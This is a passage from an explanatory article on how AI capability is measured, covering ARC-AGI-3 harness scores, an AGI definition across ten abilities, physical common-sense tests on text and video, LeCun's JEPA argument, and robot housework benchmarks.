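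Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some support to the second explanation. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this if the model had practised on many similar games, although the results aren't enough to determine what Anthropic used. Under Chollet's definition, such practice counts as experience and makes a good result less impressive.

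### Why GPT-6 Astra received two scores

ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. On the same games, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The main difference between the two setups was what information the model could retain.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra wrote them in its own shorthand. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records its position, what it is carrying and the direction it faces. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets long (called compaction).

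ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things and reports their results separately. It treats the Standard result as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies, because every model gets the same simple interface. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared the 7.8 per cent with a score of 99.9 per cent from the other harness.

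Earlier custom harnesses had raised the suspicion that the software, rather than the model, was responsible for high scores. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, then 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize concluded that the model could see the game well enough but that the hand-built strategies didn't transfer. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that scores depend on perception rather than planning. Results from two games cannot settle this, because the harness may also have helped the model to interpret the game it was built for.

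The Provider Adapter is different because its features are general. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. A general memory feature does not supply a game's rules, so the ability to discover them must lie mostly in the model, which needs a good memory to use that ability over a long game.

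How the memory helps is less clear. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best Standard score. If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to keep, much of the gain must come from a better record of earlier events in the game. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had made the case for these features, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3 per cent. The Decoder compared that score with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. However, the 38.3 per cent is probably a public-set score and not comparable with Opus 5's, because it is about three times Sol's 13.3 per cent on the public games but nearly five times its 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones.

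A harness can add much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. They reported 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The team also reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result, which tends to raise the total. People also supplied the general strategy, much as they did for the million-move Tower of Hanoi.

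The Standard harness is better for ranking models, although Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with it and loses with the adapter. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember their earlier moves and what they were thinking. They would probably do worse if they forgot everything but a page of notes after each turn. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

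With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The models cost far more than people, however. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

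### Scoring general intelligence across ten abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests a few abilities in depth, while *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in October 2025, covers many more. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, so a score of 100 would mean AGI.

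GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Much of the rise came from reasoning about new problems, where GPT-4 got 0 and GPT-5 got 7, and from mathematics, where GPT-5 got full marks by the standard of an educated adult, which is far lower than that of FrontierMath. Both models got 0 for storing long-term memories. A language model's parameters do not change while people use it, so it cannot retain a colleague's preferences from Monday to Friday unless surrounding software saves them and puts them back into the prompt.

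The ten equal weights are a choice, and the total can hide a crippling weakness, so GPT-5's total of 57 does not mean that it was 57 per cent of the way to AGI. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage, and none for that, would score 90 but would be like an employee with amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead, and argue that developers use very long prompts to make up for the missing memory.

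The Provider Adapter is a similar workaround. It lets Astra remember a game while playing it, which is enough for ARC-AGI-3, but lasting memory is a different ability. Researchers might test lasting memory by teaching a model a new game, giving it weeks of unrelated work and then checking whether it still plays well.

### Has AGI arrived?

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although it calls the model a "noticeable step-function change" in capability. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true of a job or a conversation.

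Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, concludes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard for which he knew of no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. He calls this "jagged AGI" because the model is still well behind people on important parts of many tasks. His evidence comes from his own trials, which had no comparison group of experts, and he notes that his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

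A high score on the games does not imply similar reliability even on other computer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task.

In September 2026, Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported that Gary Marcus disputed the claim that Astra is AGI. His best-known argument from the year before, that models could not reliably carry out a procedure that a 1957 program could, is now much weaker. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote its own maze solver, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game. But Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and by that paper's standard ARC-AGI-3 could not settle whether Astra is AGI, since it does not test hearing, general knowledge or lasting memory.

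Much of this dispute is about definitions, but some of it would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. For instance, a puzzle or game score cannot show that a system meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard of outperforming most professionals. To show that, researchers would have to measure how well the system does the actual work of each job.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. According to Faisal, the benchmark will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Zahavy thinks language models lack this ability.

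## Physical common sense, and whether text can teach it

The ARC-AGI games have invented rules that no player could know in advance, but the rules behind physical common sense are the same everywhere, and people learn many of them before they can talk. LeCun argues that language models cannot learn these rules properly from text. Models have had mixed results on written questions about the physical world and have done badly on video tests, but the kind of system LeCun prefers has so far done little better on the hardest video test.

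### Everyday questions in words

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical common sense using about 21,000 questions, each with two possible answers. One question is how to separate an egg yolk from the white with an empty water bottle. The first answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release the squeeze. The second is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Only the first works, because the bottle sucks up the yolk as it springs back into shape.

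The researchers paid people to write the questions, using projects from the do-it-yourself website Instructables as inspiration. Each writer gave a goal, a method that works and a similar method that does not. In about 60 per cent of the questions, the two methods differ by only one or two words. The researchers then used software to remove questions that a model could answer from patterns in the wording alone.

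The best model tested, Facebook's RoBERTa, chose correctly 77.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People scored 94.9 per cent, but that figure comes from a majority vote among people who had passed a qualifying test, so a typical person would probably score somewhat lower.

Bisk and colleagues suggested that models struggle because of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what everyone knows. Few people write that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, so a model that learns only from text may never come across it. They still thought that models trained on enough web text might eventually outscore people. The questions have been public since 2019, so a current model's high score could partly reflect their presence in its training data.

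### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026, people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many chatbots recommended walking. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the replies as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent.

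Wunderlich ran the largest test of the question, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models. Only 11 of the 53 models correctly chose to drive. When he asked each model ten more times, five, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, were right every time, and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.2 always chose to walk.

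Some answers were right for irrelevant reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It gave the same argument in all ten later attempts but recommended walking each time.

Wunderlich also had the research company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Some of the others may have tapped a button without reading. But for random answers to account for everyone who didn't choose to drive, 57 per cent of the participants would have had to pick at random. That seems high, so some people probably made the same mistake as the chatbots. An easy control question would have shown how many were paying attention.

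The wording may also have misled some models, since it does not say where the car is. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, as if the car were already there. But the missing location was not the main problem for at least one other model. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 details of the car, including where the user had parked it. Its score over 20 trials was only 30 per cent, up from 0. It reached 85 per cent when the prompt instead made it write out the situation and the task before choosing an action.

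Those instructions can become much less effective inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when it received only the instructions and the question. When the same instructions were placed inside long prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in 30 per cent of trials with one prompt and in none with another.

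*The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives the clearest account of what goes wrong. The researchers measured how strongly seven models favoured walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop at different distances. Driving to the car wash is the right choice at any distance, because the car has to be there. Yet six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres, and all seven became more inclined to walk as the distance shrank, much as they did for the coffee shop. The need to bring the car lowered their preference for walking by a roughly constant amount, so the models were weighing it against the distance instead of treating it as decisive.

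OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the exception at 100 metres, preferring driving in all six phrasings of the question. But it was right only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, which used a different distance and recorded answers differently. Results from one version of one question are therefore a poor measure of a model's physical common sense.

The question is an even poorer guide now that it is famous. In a later run by Opper, all six models chose to drive, but one mentioned the car-wash test in its answer. In Opper's larger poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. GPT-5.4 answered correctly in the smaller run, while GPT-5.4 Mini recommended walking in the larger one.

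### Knowing a fact and using it

New questions of the same type avoid the problem of using a famous one. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) produced 1,145 requests that invite a calculation but depend on something impossible. In some, a person plans to carry water in a slotted spoon, light a lighter 50 metres under water or prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today.

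Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, pointing out the problem and declining to make a plan in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, and eight models did so in less than 30 per cent. The mistake is less common in ordinary use than in this test, because the researchers kept requests that had fooled a strong model and rewrote the rest.

The scoring also counts a model as failing if it identifies the problem but does the calculation anyway. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did this in 44 per cent of cases. Adding these to the cases it handled correctly gives 71 per cent, slightly more than the 68 per cent for Opus 4.7. The two models identified the impossibility about equally often, and the large difference in their scores comes from how often they then did the calculation. A user might not mind a calculation that comes with a clear warning, but a robot that carried out the plan would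 still spill the water.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to apply it, because the numbers in the request lead them to calculate. When the researchers removed the task and asked about the underlying fact, the models often answered correctly. But the researchers tested this on cases in which a model had noticed the problem and complied anyway, so its response had already shown knowledge of the fact. The experiment is weaker evidence about cases in which a model never mentioned the problem.

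A model that can describe how a car wash works has probably learned that the car must be there. Text can evidently teach facts like these, and the difficulty seems to be retrieving the right one when it is needed. What a person expects to see when a ball rolls behind a wall is a different kind of knowledge, which few people would ever put into words.

### Impossible events on video

Psychologists study this knowledge in babies by showing them possible and impossible events and timing how long they look. A baby who looks longer at the impossible event seems to have expected something else. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) adapted the idea to test AI models in *IntPhys 2*. They made realistic clips with a video game engine to test whether a model expects objects to keep existing when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another.

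The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that either has a brick in it or is clear, and then either changes direction or keeps going straight:

| | Ball changes direction | Ball goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| Clear path | Impossible | Possible |

Each movement of the ball is possible in one clip and impossible in another, so a model can succeed only by connecting the movement with the brick, not by learning that swerving balls are suspicious. In every set, something also hides part of the scene for a while, or the camera turns away and back, so the model has to remember what was there.

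The researchers asked chatbots that accept video whether each clip was physically plausible. Other models cannot answer questions but can predict missing or future parts of a video, and for these the researchers used the size of the prediction error as a measure of surprise. A model that understands the scene should be more surprised by the impossible clip. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on the main set of clips and on the original IntPhys test, which has simpler scenes:

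| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| V-JEPA (Meta) | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | – | 53.8 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

The comparison with people is not quite even, though the differences could not explain a gap of nearly 40 points. The human figure is a majority vote of three people, who had first watched ten plausible clips to get used to the style. Some models could process only a sample of frames from each video. On the other hand, the researchers reported each model's best result from several runs, which raises the models' scores.

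V-JEPA scored 98.3 per cent on the simpler test but only 53.8 per cent, close to guessing, when the scenes were realistic and objects stayed hidden for longer. A near-perfect score on the simpler test therefore does not show that a model can cope with these harder scenes. Bordes and colleagues think the greater demand on memory is one reason for the fall.

### Results from 2026

*IntPhys 2* tested models from 2025, but newer work has found similar weaknesses. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on pairs of videos in which objects start from the same positions but differ in a hidden property, such as friction, which the model has to infer from how they moved earlier. A model gets credit only if it predicts the outcome of both videos correctly. GPT-5.5 did so for 22.4 per cent of pairs, about the same as random guessing (22.9 per cent). The paper's own system, which builds a runnable simulation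 from each video, scored only 27.1 per cent.

*PhysVista* (October 2026) distinguishes seeing from predicting. Current models did relatively well when asked where objects were, and worst when asked what would happen next or what would have happened if something had been different. Better visual perception alone may therefore not be enough to give models physical common sense.

Some models also tend to call every video plausible. In *PhyDetEx* (2025), MiniCPM-V 4.5 accepted 97.6 per cent of the plausible videos but caught only 10.4 per cent of the implausible ones, for an average accuracy of 54 per cent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMRV*, blame the training data, since nearly all real videos show physically possible events. A model that has learned what usually happens may report it regardless of what the video shows. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with ciphers when it replaced an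 unlikely message with a more natural one.

In *PhyDetEx*, different prompts made models catch more of the implausible videos but also reject more of the plausible ones. This suggests that the prompts mostly made the models more likely to label any video implausible, without making them much better at telling the two kinds apart.

One result on IntPhys 2 looks far better. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used networks that had learned only from still images. Such a network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, which usually changes smoothly from one frame to the next but changes abruptly when an object vanishes or jumps. By measuring these changes, the researchers picked out the impossible video from a pair 58.8 to 61.7 per cent of the time with single networks, 77.5 per cent with a majority vote of four, and 93.3 per cent by using the answer from whichever network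 was most confident.

The 93.3 per cent result needs independent confirmation. If the four networks made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 98 per cent of pairs, so the confidence rule would have to pick a correct network almost every time. The method also had an easier task than people did, because it compared two videos while they judged each video alone.

Even if the result holds up, it does not show that the networks understand physics, as Internò and colleagues acknowledge. Their measures are the same whether a video runs forwards or backwards, so a video of a broken glass reassembling itself would score the same as one of a glass breaking.

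Models do much better on the physics taught in classrooms. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100 per cent on mechanics problems with diagrams. Textbooks state the laws of physics and work through examples, but they don't explain how to tell that a ball should have come out from behind a wall.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs, that builds world models, meaning models that predict how a situation will change. He explained the decision at the RAISE summit in July 2026, where, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, he called large language models a dead end. His technical argument has four main steps:

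1. People learn how the physical world works mostly by watching and acting, and much of this learning comes before language.
2. The senses supply an enormous amount of information that text does not contain.
3. A model cannot learn from video in the way a language model learns from text, because it would have to predict countless details that are unpredictable.
4. Machines therefore need a different design, which learns mainly from video and predicts only the aspects of a scene that it can.

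He supports the claim about information with a calculation. A large language model may train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text, at about 3 bytes each. The upper figure gives

30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

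By this estimate, a small child has taken in as much visual data as the largest models are trained on when they use nearly all the world's public text.

LeCun uses the example of a pen standing upright on its tip to show why prediction is harder with video than with text. People can predict that the pen will fall when the hand holding it lets go, but not in which direction. A network that had to produce a single best picture of the next moment would tend to average the possibilities into a blur. A language model avoids this difficulty because it chooses from a limited number of tokens, whereas no one can list every possible video frame.

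### Predicting without drawing every pixel

LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this type on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, software hides parts of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers that describe them. Another, the predictor, uses these to guess the numbers that describe the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference between the guess and the actual description:

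error = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

Here x is the video with parts hidden, y is the full video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The network never has to redraw the hidden parts. If the exact position of every blade of grass in a field is unpredictable, the encoder can leave it out and keep the path of a ball rolling across the field. It could also record that the pen will end up lying down, without giving a direction.

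This freedom would also let the encoder give every video the same description, which would reduce the prediction error to zero without the network having learned anything. To prevent this, training updates E′ only as a running average of earlier versions of E, so E′ follows E slowly and is not adjusted directly to reduce the error.

Assran and colleagues then trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements and use those predictions to plan simple grasping tasks.

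### How well each step holds up

Few researchers would dispute that babies learn a great deal before they can speak. But this does not show that a machine must learn in the same order, or that it cannot get some of the same knowledge from text written by adults.

The calculation about data is less persuasive than it looks. The two totals are about equal, so the calculation shows only that models get a different kind of data from children, not that they get too little. Visual data are also highly redundant, because each moment looks almost the same as the one before. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's measure but learns very little. Without any visual data, people who are blind from birth still learn that objects fall and that solid things block one another.

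A defender of LeCun can answer that redundancy is useful. A model can fill in the hidden part of a video only because the rest contains clues, and it learns by finding them. People who cannot see still have touch, movement and hearing, which language models lack. These are fair points, but they shift the argument from the number of bytes to what the data contain.

V-JEPA 2 is evidence that a large quantity of video isn't enough. The model was trained on a million hours of it, more than 60 times the waking life of a four-year-old, though at a lower resolution than human sight. Yet it scored 57.5 per cent on IntPhys 2. If a child needs far less visual experience to understand that a ball can't pass through a brick, the difference must lie partly in how the child learns, perhaps in being able to touch the ball.

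Most leading models now train on images as well as text, which weakens the claim that they know the world only through words. It also makes their poor results on video more significant, because a lack of pictures no longer explains them. But a still image does not show what happens next, and a model that receives only a few frames from a clip may miss the moment when a ball passes through a brick.

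Text contains more physical knowledge than LeCun's argument implies. The car-wash studies indicate that the models often had the relevant fact but failed to use it, and a clearer prompt greatly improved some of their answers. Training on more video might not fix that kind of failure.

The evidence on predicting pixels is mixed. On the original IntPhys test, V-JEPA scored 98.3 per cent and VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored 59.4 per cent. This large gap supports LeCun's view, at least for simple scenes. But *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found no such advantage on IntPhys 2. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict physical plausibility from the internal activity of several video models. All the models scored between about 55 and 68 per cent, and those built to generate complete videos did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders.

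Video generators can also handle the falling pen, because they start from random noise and can show it falling left on one attempt and right on the next, without averaging the two. LeCun's objection is stronger against a system that must give a single prediction than against one that can sample many. He could still be right that drawing every blade of grass is a wasteful way to plan.

### Good predictions from a bad map

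Many researchers think that a network trained to predict text will develop some internal model of the world, because an accurate model would help it predict. Keyon Vafa and several colleagues tested this idea in a 2024 paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks of the type used in chatbots on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York, without giving them a map.

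The networks learned to give taxi directions in which nearly every turn was legal. The researchers then checked whether the directions fitted a single map. If two routes lead to the same junction, the same turns should be possible from there. The networks often broke this rule. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some running over the top of others.

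Because the map was faulty, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds when the researchers forced detours at just 1 per cent of turns. Networks trained on random journeys had better maps than those trained on sensible ones, probably because random journeys include streets and turns that a good driver would avoid.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and different colleagues found something similar with planets. Their network predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the force acting on a planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

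These networks were small and narrowly trained, so the results do not prove that a large chatbot has an equally poor model of the physical world. But they show that accurate predictions are weak evidence of a coherent world model. This also applies to LeCun's systems, because a JEPA learns by predicting too. It could learn rules of thumb that work on ordinary videos and fail on unusual ones, and its lower score on IntPhys 2 than on the original IntPhys is what one would expect if it had. Testing a model on detours or impossible events is a better check of its world model than testing it on situations like those in its training data.

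### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company then had no product and no research result under its own name. The closest it had was VL-JEPA, a model for images and language that LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published in December 2025. VL-JEPA reportedly matched the best models of slightly larger size on tests of visual understanding, with almost three times fewer decoding operations. This gain in efficiency isn't evidence of better physical common sense.

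The company had warned investors not to expect quick results. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project "starts with fundamental research" and contrasts it with start-ups that release a product within three months. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle gave JEPA's training goal a firmer theoretical basis but also showed that current models are still brittle.

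In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president of world models and a co-author of *IntPhys 2* and *V-JEPA 2*, said at a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that he would not discuss its product plans. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. The main public evidence for LeCun's approach is still the work he and his colleagues did at Meta.

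## Robots trained to do housework

A robot that knows a glass will break if it falls still has to find the glass, grip it firmly without cracking it, and put it in the dishwasher the right way up. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and LeCun's remark about the bar exam and the dishwasher is a recent version of it.

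### Why easy chores are hard to automate

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so thoroughly that people use them without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people find it hard.

This explains why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but it doesn't reliably predict which ones machines will master first. Navigating rough ground is as old a skill as grasping, but robots navigate far better than they grasp. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots were already delivering food and inspecting underwater cables commercially, while most work that involves handling objects was still in the laboratory. They attribute this partly to the greater precision that handling objects requires. A robot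 can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Another explanation is a shortage of data. Language models learn from trillions of words that people have written, but no one has kept a similar record of how people move their joints while they wash dishes. Videos show hands at work but don't record how hard they press. One of the main public collections of robot housework, described below, contains 1,950 hours of demonstrations, about an eighth of the hours a four-year-old has been awake.

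Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human dexterity depends on the thousands of touch sensors in each hand. A person with numbed fingertips struggles even to strike a match. Brooks therefore doubts that robots can become dexterous by learning from videos, which don't record what the hands feel.

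In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Robots from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, did both using only cameras. But Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots succeeded only about 52 per cent of the time across the challenges, and took about five times as long as a person to use a key. So touch isn't necessary for such tasks, though it may be needed to do them reliably.

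### How a vision-language-action model works

Many robots that attempt housework run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A widely used example is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025.

Training begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Software records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's commands. The operator may repeat a single task hundreds of times.

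The network trained on these recordings has two main parts. The larger one, the backbone, is trained on images and text before it receives any robot data, so it starts with some information about what a mug looks like. It converts each camera image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The smaller part, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal activations to produce the movements.

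A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, but the action expert starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into motor commands. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, explain the method, called flow matching, as they used it in a modified π0.5. Each sequence has 30 steps, and each step has 23 numbers that control the base, torso, arms and grippers. During training, software takes a sequence a from a demonstration and mixes it with random noise ε:

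x = t × ε + (1 − t) × a

Here t is between 0 and 1, and at t = 1 the mixture is pure noise. The action expert receives the mixture x, t and the information from the backbone, and learns to output the difference ε − a. Suppose the demonstrated command a is 0.8, the noise ε is −0.4 and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2, and the correct output is −1.2. Subtracting half of that output from the mixture gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is the demonstrated command.

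When the robot is working, the action expert has no demonstration to recover, so it starts from pure noise. It predicts the difference, subtracts a small part of it, and repeats these two steps several times until it has a sequence of movements that suits the scene.

Many situations allow more than one good movement, just as LeCun's pen can fall in more than one direction. A robot could pick up a cup with either hand, for example, but the average of those two movements would miss the cup. Starting from random noise lets the network produce one of these movements instead of averaging them.

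The 30 steps cover about one second. The robot carries out most of them, takes new pictures and predicts the next sequence. The unused steps guide the start of that sequence so that the arm does not jerk.

Images alone don't always show which stage of a task a robot has reached. For example, a robot holding a radio sees almost the same scene whether it has just picked the radio up or is about to put it back. Larchenko and colleagues therefore added a component that estimates the stage.

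### A hundred chores in a simulator

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run from Stanford University, compares robot systems on the same household tasks in simulation. The simulator, OmniGibson, models whole homes, including doors and drawers that open, cloth, liquids, and food that changes when the robot cooks or slices it. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms with simple grippers. Cameras on its head and wrists provide images and distance measurements. The robot also senses the position of its own body, but it has no sense of touch.

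The first challenge, in 2025, had 50 tasks, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking hot dogs. Each task took human operators 6.6 minutes on average. The second kept those tasks and added 50 more. Its official page, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), lists seven homes and 20,000 teleoperated demonstrations, or 200 per task.

The organisers rank entries by a partial-credit score called the q-score. Each task has a list of conditions that must be true at the end. If the task is to put three books in a box and close it, a robot that packs the books but leaves the box open meets three of the four conditions and scores 0.75. The same attempt counts as a failure in the full-task success rate.

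The robot's time limit was twice the length of the average human demonstration in 2025 and one and a half times that length in 2026. The limit applies to time inside the simulation, which can pause while the model calculates, whereas a pan in a real kitchen would keep heating.

### What the scores show

The winner in 2025, the modified π0.5 from Larchenko and colleagues, had a q-score of 0.260 on the organisers' private test and completed 12.4 per cent of tasks in full, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The best results in 2026 were far higher. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give the official top six:

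| Team | Partial credit (q-score) | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

A Huawei team also called The North Star had come fourth in 2025, with a q-score of 0.120.

The two measures can be combined to find how far the failed attempts got. If s is the full-task success rate and f is the average credit for a failed attempt, then

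q-score = s + (1 − s) × f

The 2026 winner's failed attempts met about 39 per cent of the conditions on average, compared with 16 per cent for the 2025 winner. The best robots now finish more tasks and also get further when they fail, although a household might not value a partly finished task.

The new tasks do not explain the rise in scores. IF1001, the team of He and colleagues, tested its system on the public versions of the tasks. The system scored 0.588 on the original 50, compared with 0.261 for the 2025 winner, and 0.639 on the 50 new ones.

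Returning members of the 2025 winning team made a smaller but well-documented improvement. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report that the score of their learned policy (the network that chooses the robot's movements) rose from 0.260 to 0.371 on the same 50 tasks, even though it had a quarter less time. They trained it for longer and on twice as many tasks, but they also changed the model and fixed errors, so they cannot tell how much each change helped. One error was in the training data, where some operators had kept moving after finishing a chore. These extra recordings had often led the robot to stop too early.

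The policy scored 0.392 across all 100 tasks. The team's full entry, which handed some tasks to a general-purpose language model, scored 0.446 and came ninth. The organisers did not retest the entry privately, so both scores are self-reported.

Self-reported scores can differ considerably from official ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a q-score of 0.641 and full success on 45.4 per cent of the public tasks for a system called A²-MEAS. On the private test, Anyverse's entry of the same name had a q-score of 0.498 and full success on 32.0 per cent of tasks. The published system may be a later version, or the developers may have adjusted it to suit the public tasks. IF1001's self-reported score of 0.613 almost matches its official one.

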